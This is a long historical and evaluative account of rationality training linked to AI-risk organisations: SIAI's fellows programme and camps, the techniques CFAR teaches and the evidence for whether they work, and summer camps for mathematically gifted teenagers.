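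He said openly that he spent little of his time in the house on research. He helped with an economics paper until it became clear that others were more productive at writing papers, and then looked after the computers. At first only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so he got his licence at 24. When Sotala interviewed him, he was learning web programming at another member's start-up. He hoped to find a steady software job and pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

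Other fellows had similarly mixed duties. One who stayed for a month taught somebody to program in C, helped write a grant application, proofread, and drafted a paper on how AI systems might run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Yudkowsky, who was struggling with a book on rationality, found that he wrote faster with someone watching. With Sotala beside him, he broke his record for words written in a day. Fellows chose their own projects, and Sotala found the lack of structure hard at first. During his stay, the fellows began awarding themselves points for work based on how valuable it seemed.

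Blume thought the programme existed to create a large, connected community of capable people who would keep working on the problem. By that standard the errands were not wasted, nor were the conversations, which several fellows valued most. Such a community also passes on beliefs. When asked how likely humanity was to survive, Blume said that "folks smarter than me" put the chance of extinction at around 60 per cent, and he adopted their figure. These experts were largely his friends and colleagues, and nobody had a record of correct forecasts on the subject, so the usual reasons for deferring to experts were weaker here.

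Records of what fellows did afterwards are patchy, and someone who went home after three weeks and forgot about AI would have had little reason to leave one. Sotala went on to write academic papers about AI risk. Blume was heading for a job that would pay for other people's work. Another visitor planned to rise as high as he could in a field he enjoyed and donate money, and wrote that he was now "in the network" if a chance to do more came up. The fellowship could also lead to a job at SIAI. When Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a blog about atheism, mentioned that his savings would not last, a commenter told him that SIAI would house him as a fellow and probably employ him afterwards. Within months he was teaching at its camps, and he later became its executive director.

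### The minicamp

By the end of 2010 the fellows had left Santa Clara. A traveller asked on LessWrong *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* and learned that the programme was in temporary quarters pending a move to a permanent home. The programme closed at the end of March 2011, and SIAI shifted from giving people projects to teaching them.

The first course was a minicamp in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June. SIAI had rented a house for a longer camp, and Salamon decided to use the free week that came at the start of the lease. She received 112 applications for just over 20 places. SIAI paid for lodging, food and teaching because, she explained, it needed more rational, effective people who could do research, fund it or use their influence. She preferred newcomers to former fellows so that SIAI would meet more people.

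The camp was planned as sixteen three-hour sessions. Eight covered rationality, including rough numerical estimates and the use of probability theory in daily life. Five covered social skills such as body language, courage and dress, and three covered existential risk. One applicant wondered how to describe the camp to his parents without making it sound like a cult, and another reader suggested "Summer program at an AI think-tank". The link with fund-raising bothered some people. One was uncomfortable with holding a camp to increase donations and suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, sticking to "the party line about raising the sanity waterline".

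One participant had thought SIAI was a little like a religion but came away reassured. He reported that the organisers never pressed anyone for money and, if anything, said too little about existential risk.

In *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, Salamon (2012) published the results of an anonymous survey taken at the end of the week. On a scale from zero to ten, participants gave an average of 9.3 for being glad they had come and 8.8 for enjoying one another's company. Their average scores for improvement were lower, at 7.2 for social skills and 6.9 for epistemic rationality. One reader of the results warned that people are poor judges of such courses just after taking them, when they want to justify the effort and stay loyal to new friends. When another reader asked to see the criticisms, Salamon posted those too.

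One participant, writing almost a year later, reported lasting changes. He dressed better and was more at ease with strangers. He had never wanted children, but when his wife said that she did, he set out to change his feelings by spending time around children and dwelling on the good moments. It worked, and he had his vasectomy reversed. Whether or not his beliefs had become more accurate, this was a large change in his life, and he was glad of it.

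### Ten weeks of boot camp

Jasen Murray, who had run the fellowship, had more ambitious plans for the rest of the summer. In *Rationality Boot Camp*, Murray (2011) announced a ten-week course, six days a week, for about ten people. They would meditate, learn to draw to notice details they usually missed, and practise "rejection therapy", making requests that others are bound to refuse. Some would finish at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Murray also promised to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training" with A/B tests, in which groups do different exercises and the organisers compare the results.

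Readers liked the idea but doubted the scale. One calculated that the course would take 660 hours at the pace of army training, and advised Murray to run a single week first and learn from the mistakes. Another asked whether she could refuse particular exercises, since she made a point of never feeling bound by anything she hadn't specifically agreed to. A third thought detailed consent was especially important because a boot camp is designed to immerse people and can have some of the effects of a cult.

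John Faben, who had read all of LessWrong, kept a diary of the opening sessions. In *The first four days* (Faben, 2011), he describes asking strangers to swap T-shirts and going into at least three shops to request free ice cream. He enjoyed this but could not see the use. In a class on body language taught by Muehlhauser, the students practised eye contact by trying to stare at one another for fifteen minutes, an exercise borrowed from Scientology. Muehlhauser explained that the skill helps when listening to people or talking to those of high status, but Faben was unconvinced.

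Salamon's classes were closer to the subject of the Sequences. In one game, each player privately guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard the others' guesses and reasons, and guessed again. This let players feel what it is like to change a belief in response to evidence. Faben suspected that he moved too little towards the others and that some of them moved too much. Every question had a known answer, so the players could have checked this, but nobody kept proper records, which he thought was probably a mistake. In another game, pairs had to defend their guesses heatedly to notice what rationalising feels like, but Faben and his partner could not make themselves care about a fact they could look up in seconds. He got more from an exercise in giving the actual causes of his beliefs rather than the best arguments he could find for them afterwards.

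In a comment under the diary, Salamon suggested that he separate learning from judging by throwing himself into the exercises, as one suspends disbelief at a film, and deciding later whether they were worthwhile. She added that SIAI was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such camps and that she welcomed criticism. Her advice is reasonable for learning to dance or speak a language, because the result is easy to see. People are much worse at telling whether their own reasoning has improved, so a judgement postponed for ten weeks would have to rest on measurements, and the teachers had missed an easy chance to collect some in the first week.

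Faben still expected to benefit from living with ten bright, interesting people. Another participant later remembered the company warmly and still used much of what he had learned. He thought he had become more successful since the camp, but could not tell whether it had contributed.

### A separate organisation

Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates CFAR's articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011, while the boot camp was still running. The founders first called the organization the Feynman Foundation and adopted its present name in 2012. In a plan entitled *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, SIAI explained that having another organization run the training would let the institute concentrate on AI safety. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and beneficial.

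The split suited the teachers as well. In the spring of 2012 they advertised three more minicamps, at $650 for three days and $1,500 for a week. The minicamps no longer included sessions on existential risk, but interested guests could discuss it in individual meetings. Someone who wanted only to make better decisions could now, at least in principle, pay for a course and ignore AI.

### GiveWell's assessment

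Early in 2011, before the camps, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had asked Murray and others what SIAI did with its money. According to the notes in Karnofsky (2011), the fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the roughly $500,000 the institute spent each year. They described the fellowship mostly as a way to bring interesting people to the house for a few months and said that donations had almost covered its cost, but they gave no count of researchers trained.

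Karnofsky agreed that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that SIAI's people were the ones to prevent it. He argued that if they had rare insight and unusual "general rationality", they should be able to turn it into achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents, successful products or respected publications. He suggested speech recognition or translation software as harmless ways to prove themselves. He also rejected any case for donating that amounted to Pascal's mugging, and SIAI replied that it did not rely on such an argument.

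His hosts pointed to two supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had spent days looking for someone with a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and found nobody. The hosts also said that they had often changed direction, leaving projects unfinished, and that publishing discoveries about AI could hasten the danger they wanted to prevent. That worry looks stronger now, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. But a policy of secrecy also means that an organisation never has to show it has made any discoveries, and SIAI accepted that an outsider was right to wait for evidence.

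In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer critique on LessWrong and declined to recommend the institute to donors. He argued that its staff had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, giving people information without acting on its own. He also repeated his doubt that they were more rational than other people, because he saw little evidence of it in their record. Muehlhauser, by then in charge, conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's management and listed improvements. Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to make useful plans would raise many of the same dangers. LessWrong's readers were at least willing to reward an outsider who told them they overrated themselves. They have since given the critique 316 points and the institute's main reply 71.

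Karnofsky later moved towards SIAI's position on AI, writing in 2016 that he had changed his mind about how important the risk was. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, made it a priority and later funded MIRI heavily. This may be late evidence for the rationality he had doubted, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated the danger as urgent years before he did. But it is a single judgement by people who had not learned to reason at a camp, so it doesn't show whether a course like Murray's could teach others to make such judgements.

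## What the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops teach, and whether it works

CFAR kept SIAI's idea that people learn to reason better by living together for a while and practising on their own problems. Its main product was the mainline workshop, a general course of about four and a half days, open to people of any occupation. Between 2012 and 2020 it ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, some of them specialised. When it announced new workshops in 2025, it changed some of the classes but kept the format.

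### Four and a half days in one house

According to CFAR's 2025 announcement, about 25 guests arrive on a Wednesday evening and join five instructors and a few volunteers in a large house, where most people sleep in shared rooms. The staff give everyone digital flash cards with the other guests' names and faces.

The next two days are mostly classes. Guests write a "bugs list" of things in their lives they would like to change, which might range from unanswered email to an unhappy career. In a typical class, an instructor explains a technique and the guests try it in pairs on their own problems. They eat together, and in the evenings they give short talks, sit around a fire or keep talking.

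These conversations could last most of the night. An attendee at an early workshop, in January 2013, wrote in *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* that classes started early and people stayed up late because they enjoyed talking so much. By the last day, attendees and instructors were worn out. The writer strongly recommended the workshop, but suggested offering everyone modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake.

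In the second half, the 2025 version introduces fewer techniques and gives guests more time to combine and apply them. The fourth day of the November workshop included three and a half hours of "Questing", which guests did in pairs. One person, the "hero", worked on any problem for about ten minutes while the other, the "sidekick", helped as directed, and then they swapped. Guests rated this the best activity of the workshop. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, similar exercises in earlier years left many people feeling hurried or even attacked. Guests go home on Sunday night or Monday morning.

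### Why the guests live together

Salamon recalled, in reply to readers of *Why CFAR's Mission?* (Salamon, 2016), that CFAR first tried classes of one to three hours and non-residential courses of one or more days. It ran its first residential workshop after six months. Participants in residential events were far more likely to give high scores when asked whether they were glad they had come, and the staff thought they engaged more fully with the material.

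She thinks strangers need about two days to get used to one another, which leaves two and a half days for unusually frank conversation. She also believes that people let themselves think in a new way only when those around them are doing the same and seem happy. Away from their email and ordinary commitments, guests would ask whether they wanted to stay in a career, or whether they could learn mathematics after all. The format also helped the staff, who could watch someone try a technique, guess why it had failed and suggest a change the same afternoon.

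One reader, Xachariah, objected that CFAR was running a crash course even though people remember more when they spread their practice over weeks, as LessWrong itself often advised. Salamon replied that she would choose another method for memorising facts, but that CFAR was teaching a way of thinking. The course also continued after participants went home, with emails, group calls, individual sessions and partners who checked on each other's progress. In 2015 CFAR added written exercises and recruited former participants as mentors.

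Salamon's defence depends heavily on how guests felt and what staff thought they saw, the same weak kind of evidence that SIAI had for its minicamp. Some of the techniques also seem to work in shorter sessions. *Retrospective on teaching rationality workshops* describes separate afternoon classes, each about 90 minutes long, on four of the techniques for an effective altruism group in Cambridge. The teacher thought the classes were very successful, and agreed with CFAR that people learn this material by doing it and that a structured setting makes them more likely to practise. These classes had structure without the shared house, but the teacher's impression of success is no better as evidence than Salamon's.

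The shared house may matter most for larger changes, such as leaving a career. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years and wrote its handbook, points out that people also become vulnerable when they question their goals for days among instructors of higher status. He discourages his own friends and family from attending the new workshops, and CFAR itself advises people with a history of mania or psychosis against attending.

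### Guests and fees

About 1,900 guests have attended CFAR's longer programmes. Salamon told a reader in 2016 that CFAR looked for people whom it could easily help to think well, and who were likely to have a useful effect on the world if they did. In practice this favoured science and mathematics students, although CFAR also gave financial aid to several aspiring politicians and civil servants.

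A CFAR workshop cost $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. In 2012 that was equivalent to about $5,500 in 2025 money. Earlier that year, the founders had asked $1,500 for a week-long minicamp. In 2025 CFAR introduced a sliding scale of prices, which include food and lodging. People under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year pay $2,000, and those without dependents who earn more than $170,000 pay the full $5,000. Anyone who decides two weeks later that the workshop wasn't worth it can ask for a refund.

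### The techniques

The CFAR handbook collects the results of roughly the organisation's first five years of work on simple techniques that anyone could apply to their own problems. Sabien (2021), in *Participant Handbook*, warns people who have never attended a workshop that neither the book nor the workshop gives straightforward instructions for thinking better. Most of the techniques do have definite steps, though, and with practice people are supposed to be able to do many of them in about five seconds, without pen and paper.

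A **trigger-action plan** ties a new habit to something that already happens. A person who wants more exercise might decide to take the stairs at work more often. That decision doesn't specify when to act, so she picks a trigger she can't miss, such as the feel of the building's door handle, and a simple first action, such as turning towards the stairs. She then vividly imagines the sequence several times, so that touching the handle brings the action to mind. After a week or two she checks whether the plan is working. If she remembers every time but still takes the lift, a better trigger won't help, and she needs to find out why she doesn't want to take the stairs.

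The **inner simulator** is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that produces expectations without deliberate reasoning. For example, most people can picture a glass near the edge of a table and feel that it is about to fall. A technique called "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law (anything that can go wrong will), uses these expectations to test a plan. A person imagines that their plan has already failed and notices how surprised they feel. If they aren't very surprised, they ask what probably went wrong, change the plan and repeat the exercise until failure would shock them. Outside CFAR, people usually call this a premortem.

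In **goal factoring**, a person lists everything she hopes to get from something she does or is thinking of doing, and everything she dislikes about it. She then looks for other ways to get each benefit and imagines doing those instead. If she feels reluctant, she has probably left something off the list.

In a **resolve cycle**, a person sets a timer for five minutes and tries to solve a problem completely. If that fails, they spend another five minutes listing five-minute actions that might help, and then do one of them. The exercise is meant for problems that people have put off for months without working on them.

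**Hamming questions** help people decide which problem to work on. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they were not working on them. CFAR asks workshop participants the same questions about their own lives. In a "Hamming circle", a few people take turns describing their biggest problem while the others help them think about it.

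**Double crux** is a method for two people who disagree. A claim is a crux for someone if changing her mind about it would also change her mind about the main question. The two look for a crux they share, then investigate that instead of the original question. Participants might practise on how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970, without looking it up, or on which charities do the most good. CFAR also taught "internal double crux", a version for conflicts within one person.

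### An example

Suppose a small AI safety research group offers a year's work to Ruth, who is halfway through a mathematics degree. She is thinking of leaving university to take it.

She starts with goal factoring. Leaving would let her work on a problem she considers urgent, learn from better researchers and escape lectures that bore her. She would also lose the degree and worry her parents. She could change courses to deal with the boredom and learn from the group on a summer placement. But when she imagines doing both and staying at university, she feels disappointed. She realises that she also wants to prove to herself that she acts on her beliefs, and adds this to the list. The motive is real, but once she has written it down, it looks like a poor reason to give up a degree.

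She now considers taking a year's leave of absence instead of dropping out. Using her inner simulator, she imagines that a year has passed and the plan has failed. This doesn't surprise her, because she can easily picture the group running out of money after six months and the university refusing to take her back early. She asks the university about returning mid-year. When she imagines failure again, she pictures herself stuck on a problem with nobody free to help, so she asks the group for a weekly meeting with a supervisor. She repeats this until she can no longer think of a likely way for the year to go wrong.

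Her father still thinks she should graduate first. He would drop his objection if the university guaranteed her place, but this is not a shared crux, because Ruth would want to go even without a guarantee. They keep looking and find that Ruth would stay if the group were just as willing to take her after graduation, and that her father would agree to the leave if this were her only chance. So they disagree about whether the offer will still be open in eighteen months, which Ruth can ask the group by email.

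Ruth now has a better plan and has found a fact that could change it, but she has not examined her belief that the AI problem is urgent. Goal factoring and Murphyjitsu help people pursue the goals they already have, so they mostly train instrumental rationality. Double crux can test a belief if someone present disagrees with it and knows enough to argue. A guest who wanted to question the danger of AI might have had trouble finding such a person at a workshop where several of the staff took that danger for granted.

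### An early randomised trial

The journalist Jennifer Kahn attended a workshop and described it in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 2016. She observed that CFAR's emphasis on science and tedious amounts of practice set it apart from most self-help, which promises great change for little effort. But she found that it had a familiar underlying promise, that a better version of oneself is within reach.

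CFAR tried to find out whether it kept that promise. For its first camps in 2012, it chose some participants at random, admitting 15 applicants and using 17 others as a control group. CFAR (2013) reported in *Why CFAR?* that income, happiness and exercise showed no visible upward trend a year later. Participants improved on brief measures of emotional stability and of self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle problems. But the survey had many questions, and when researchers test many outcomes, a few usually look significant by chance.

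With so few people, the trial could hardly have settled the matter. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups of about 16 reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) or more. Few courses have effects that large. Salamon said the staff knew this in advance and ran the trial mainly to find out which questions to test more carefully later.

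CFAR was slow to publish the full results and later called the delay a mistake. For a time, its website claimed it was "breaking new ground" by studying rationality training with randomised trials. When a reader pointed out that no paper had appeared, CFAR conceded the claim was out of date.

### The 2015 study

CFAR's most thorough evaluation, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015), has no control group. It covers workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015. Dan Keys, a CFAR researcher, surveyed 196 participants about a week before they attended and again about a year later. Of these, 135 (69 per cent) answered the second survey. Their average age was about 27.

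Keys reports each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. If *d* is 0.3, the average participant a year later would rank at the 62nd percentile of the original group, up from the 50th. The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Change after about a year (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
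| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
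| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, since 13 of the 24 measures improved significantly and chance would produce about one. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 59 days on average, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They were also more satisfied with their love lives, chiefly because the share in a relationship had risen from 58 to 67 per cent.

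Most of the answers are self-reports, however, and a workshop can change what people think they ought to say. CFAR teaches participants to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful. Keys therefore advises readers to put less weight on answers about these two topics, which contributed to the study's two largest effects. He was also surveying two friends of each participant, who had less reason to give flattering answers, but those results were not ready in time.

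People who gained nothing may also have ignored the second survey. If everyone who failed to reply had stayed the same, the effects would shrink by almost a third, and the improvement in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to about 0.25. Keys suspects this is too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, he pressed people until 88 per cent had answered, and their average improvement was the same as in the full group.

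The lack of a control group is a harder problem, because some of these people might have improved anyway. Keys replies that happiness and emotional stability do not normally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year, whereas he found an increase of 0.24. The gap between surveys also varied from about six to eighteen months. If people were improving steadily for other reasons, those with longer gaps should have improved more, but they did not.

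This is good evidence against steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a quick recovery. Someone who signs up for a workshop because her life feels stuck may be having a bad few months. If she would have recovered within half a year without CFAR, the six-month and eighteen-month surveys would show similar results. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. On a scale from −10 for low to 10 for high, their answers averaged 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

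He decided against another randomised trial because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and turning them away for a year. To detect an effect of 0.36 reliably, a simple comparison needs about 120 people in each group, which is more in total than the 196 guests in his study. Readers suggested comparing the guests with people who had wanted to come but had a clash of dates, but CFAR thought there would be too few of them. It also considered surveying newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants, but did not do so for this study. These people would have differed from the guests, but surveying them could still have shown whether people interested in self-improvement were getting happier without a workshop.

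### Did guests reason better?

The study provides the least evidence about the skill that first justified the training. Keys writes that the study did not focus on the accuracy of guests' beliefs or their effect on the world. He did test for four reasoning errors, giving each question to half the guests before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that people could not learn the answers. Three of the tests detected no bias in the group before or after the workshop, so they could not have shown an improvement.

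The fourth was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 per cent got it right, compared with 43 per cent of those who answered afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, and even if real, it would be weak evidence about anyone's career decisions.

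In 2016 a reader, alyssavance, asked Salamon for examples of problems that guests had solved by making their beliefs more accurate. Salamon listed small ones, such as estimating how long they would spend commuting in a year or finding the crux of an argument about trivia. For larger problems, she said there was "not much to point to as yet". Another reader, elharo, said they had learned useful things from CFAR, but that almost all of them were instrumental. By 2022 Salamon was writing about why CFAR "didn't get farther".

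Outsiders have also disagreed about how to judge the changes CFAR did find. In the discussion under *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, one reader noted that psychologists conventionally call effects between 0.2 and 0.5 small. Another replied that the same effect on men's height would mean a gain of up to two inches, and that millions would queue for a four-day course that offered it. A third said the changes should be compared with those produced by other ways of changing people. On average, psychotherapy and similar treatments shift personality scores by about 0.37 over roughly six months. CFAR's changes in personality were smaller, but its workshops lasted only four days. Both figures include studies without control groups, so neither measures the effect of treatment alone.

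Keys told the same readers that he used standard psychological measures mainly to check that the workshops were doing something. The results came too late, and varied too much between workshops, to help an instructor improve a particular class. In *Metrics and Milestones*, part of a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, CFAR committed to devising clear measures within six months, including one of changes in guests' plans to do good. In its later impact report, CFAR (2017) concentrated on what alumni had gone on to do, and acknowledged how hard it is to know what they would have done without the workshops.

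### Evidence from other training

The best evidence for any single CFAR technique concerns trigger-action plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. The handbook chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* cites an analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants. People who made such plans did better than control groups who did not, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations across all the studies and 0.59 in the 34 studies of personal and health goals. Both effects are larger than any in CFAR's own study. They show that the method helps people do what they already intend to do, which is a different skill from judging whether a belief is true.

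Independent experiments on judgement suggest that people can learn that skill too. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch an instructional video or play a computer game that gave feedback on their biased judgements. The game reduced several biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent two to three months later, and the video reduced them by about 19 per cent or more at both times. These results are better than those of many older debiasing studies that Yudkowsky had surveyed. However, the follow-up tests covered the same biases that people had trained on, so doing well on them is easier than noticing a bias in an argument one cares about.

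The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used a tougher test in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. The team gave some of them, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. They scored everyone by squaring the gap between each forecast and what happened, so that large errors counted heavily. Over the four years, trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones.

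Together these trials support the LessWrong argument's claim that people can learn to reason better. They are weaker evidence for CFAR's course, which spent much of its time on plans, motives and habits. The instruction in the trials also took only about an hour, and participants didn't live together, so a residential workshop may be an expensive way to teach accuracy, whatever its effect on people's willingness to change their lives. The forecasters could also learn from their mistakes because their questions usually had answers within months, which is seldom possible for people worried about extinction.

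CFAR could still have borrowed the method of scoring. RomeoStevens, another of the readers who questioned Salamon in 2016, suggested comparing participants' results before and after a workshop on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. This would not have covered everything CFAR wanted to teach, but it would have tested participants' beliefs against actual events instead of relying on their own assessments.

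## Summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers

Participants in CFAR's 2015 study were about 27 on average, an age by which most people have chosen a field. CFAR also helped run a camp for people who hadn't yet chosen one, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which first met in August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley. The eight-day camp was free and took applications from any high-school student, including those starting high school that autumn. Two similar programmes followed, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and the much more expensive Atlas Fellowship.

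### SPARC

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists five founders of the camp. Anna Salamon and Andrew Critch came from CFAR, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were doctoral students in computer science, and Yan Zhang was a mathematician who became the camp's director. They invited 30 to 35 students each summer, and from 2013 the camp usually lasted nearly two weeks.

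Most of the students had done very well in national or international mathematics competitions, and the founders thought such people rarely needed more mathematics. In *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, Critch argued that many never apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world's problems. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, he planned to teach mathematical tools for large decisions, such as comparing public policies, as well as how to notice biases and practical skills such as talking to strangers. Zhang later brought in a few gifted writers, who he thought had something the olympiad competitors lacked.

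SPARC's *Student life* lists three morning seminars in groups of six to eight, an afternoon of electives, activities and free time, and a guest talk after dinner. Two days have no classes. Evan Chen, who attended in 2013 and 2014, described in *Things SPARC* a class on posture and another on expanding one's comfort zone, for which he learned to climb trees. He credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used.

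A later student wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR had started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA" (effective altruism), and that its focus had since broadened. This account is second-hand, but Critch's fund-raising appeal partly supports it. He used AI safety as his example of a problem that needed great analytical minds, and he cited alumni joining student groups on effective altruism and the future of humanity as evidence that SPARC was working.

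Over the summers of 2016 and 2017, the camp held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Some were technical, such as Steinhardt's on TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". The two summers had room for about fifty morning seminars, at three a day, so these classes took up perhaps a fifth of the seminar time. The founders thought that talking after a class often had more effect than the class itself, and they set aside time for group discussions and one-to-one meetings.

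Chen's list of a dozen things he learned at SPARC mentions neither AI nor effective altruism. He warned in 2018 that the camp had changed direction substantially since his last visit in 2015, so his list is evidence only about the camp's early years.

### ESPR

CFAR tried the same format in Europe in 2016 with an eight-day pilot called EuroSPARC, for about 20 students. It renamed the camp ESPR the following year and moved it to Britain. In 2019 ESPR became independent under a new director, Jan Kulveit, and its organisers now work through FABRIC, a non-profit in Prague. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, about 30 students aged 16 to 19 spend ten days with a dozen staff in a sixteenth-century mansion in Somerset. Teaching, food and lodging are free, and students can apply for help with travel.

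ESPR also publishes an example of a day, which starts at nine with comments on the day before. The first class is about how to change a belief in response to new information, such as a positive medical test. The second is about what stops talented people from setting ambitious goals, and the third, "Defense against the dark arts", is about noticing when a speaker or a car salesman is persuading people with something other than reasons. After lunch the students take a walk and look for things they have never wondered about, such as why a wall has a stain, and then take a class on misleading statistics. Later they run their own sessions on anything from swing dancing to mathematical logic, and the day ends with mathematics at midnight. All the classes are optional, and alumni consistently tell the organisers that the other people were the point of the camp.

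No class that day is about AI. Davey probably exaggerated in describing ESPR in 2018 as explicitly focused on AI risk. *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*, by the camp's funder, Open Philanthropy, had described a curriculum on a variety of topics, mostly scientific and mathematical. By 2024 FABRIC was also running a separate camp with technical classes on AI, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), for people aged 16 to 21. AI remains one subject among many at ESPR.

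### The Atlas Fellowship

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a free summer programme and a $50,000 scholarship each. That summer 111 fellows from 18 countries attended one of five 11-day sessions in Berkeley. In 2023 the organisers cut the scholarship to $10,000 and accepted applicants as young as 13.

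According to the website that later carried the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), applicants filled in a short form, spent two to five hours on written answers, and then had one or more video interviews. One question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. Another was a version of CFAR's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George that replaced marriages with genes. Atlas used it to find teenagers who could already solve it.

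The second year's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* lists accurate reasoning, markets, mathematical modelling and integrity among the core subjects. The risk from artificial general intelligence was an elective, along with climate change and ending poverty. AI probably had a larger role than this suggests, since the website also advertised a special focus on it. One fellow remembered debates about their "wackiest beliefs", experiments with AI models, laser tag and a search for inconsistent prices in prediction markets.

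### Why funders paid

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years. The camp had cost about $90,000 in 2015, and most of its instructors were volunteers. Open Philanthropy (2016) admitted it was hard to assess the effect of a young programme whose alumni were mostly still students. Open Philanthropy's staff relied instead on their high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' obvious talent. They hoped some students would become more aware of effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI.

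The grant was also meant to give the instructors more time for research. Christiano and Steinhardt were spending time on travel bookings and fund-raising, so the grant would pay half the salary of a logistics manager. This benefit didn't depend on the camp changing any student's mind. The funder's main worry was that the manager would report to CFAR, whose management it doubted.

The wider argument for working with teenagers is that they can still change direction easily. Mike Blume gave up a doctorate in physics after Salamon persuaded him to work on AI, whereas a 17-year-old who found the same argument convincing could apply for a different degree. Teenagers also have more free time than adults, and fewer organisations compete for their attention. Talent is harder to find in schools than in universities, which have already selected their students, but mathematics competitions solve much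 of that problem.

The main drawback is how long students take to become researchers. A student who went to EuroSPARC at 16 would be about 26 in 2026, perhaps just finishing a doctorate. That is a long wait for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a decade. Some advocates of outreach to schools have also argued that young people are easier to convince because they have lower standards for who counts as knowledgeable. If so, a teenager's agreement is weak evidence that the argument was good.

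### What the alumni did

Most of what is known about the alumni comes from the organisers, apart from surveys by funders. Critch reported the student groups at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2018 Davey mentioned alumni who had founded AlphaSheets, a company that made programmable spreadsheets for finance, and others who ran a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. SPARC now says its alumni include world-class researchers and leaders of highly valued companies. ESPR reports almost 400 alumni in its community, most of them university students or younger, whose work includes AI research, music and science fiction. One Atlas fellow helped develop a proposal for an international AI verification agency and credited the programme with inspiring the work.

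None of these reports gives the share of alumni who work on AI safety, and a teenager who has won an international medal is likely to do well without attending a ten-day seminar program. Atlas was unusually well placed to study what its camp added, because in 2023 it planned to give up to 100 finalists $1,000 and a book but no place at the camp. These finalists would have been somewhat weaker applicants on average, but comparing their later choices with those of the fellows would still have been far more informative than a list of successes.

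### Whether a camp should steer minors

*The road you might want to take*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, warns of "passive prescriptivism" in programmes for people under 18, where students may adopt the outlook of adults they admire without being told what to believe. The post concerns two other programmes, Leaf and Non-Trivial, and its author was quite uncertain and relied on anecdotes. But the worry applies at least as much to a residential camp, where students spend day and night with such adults.

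Zhang told Davey that effective altruism often came up in conversation at SPARC, but that the staff did not press students to join the movement. He thought it was healthier to expose them to good ideas, and said the camp aimed to prepare future leaders in any field, including medicine and law. In 2017 SPARC made half its classes optional. ESPR teaches students to notice manipulation and lets them control the agenda on the last day.

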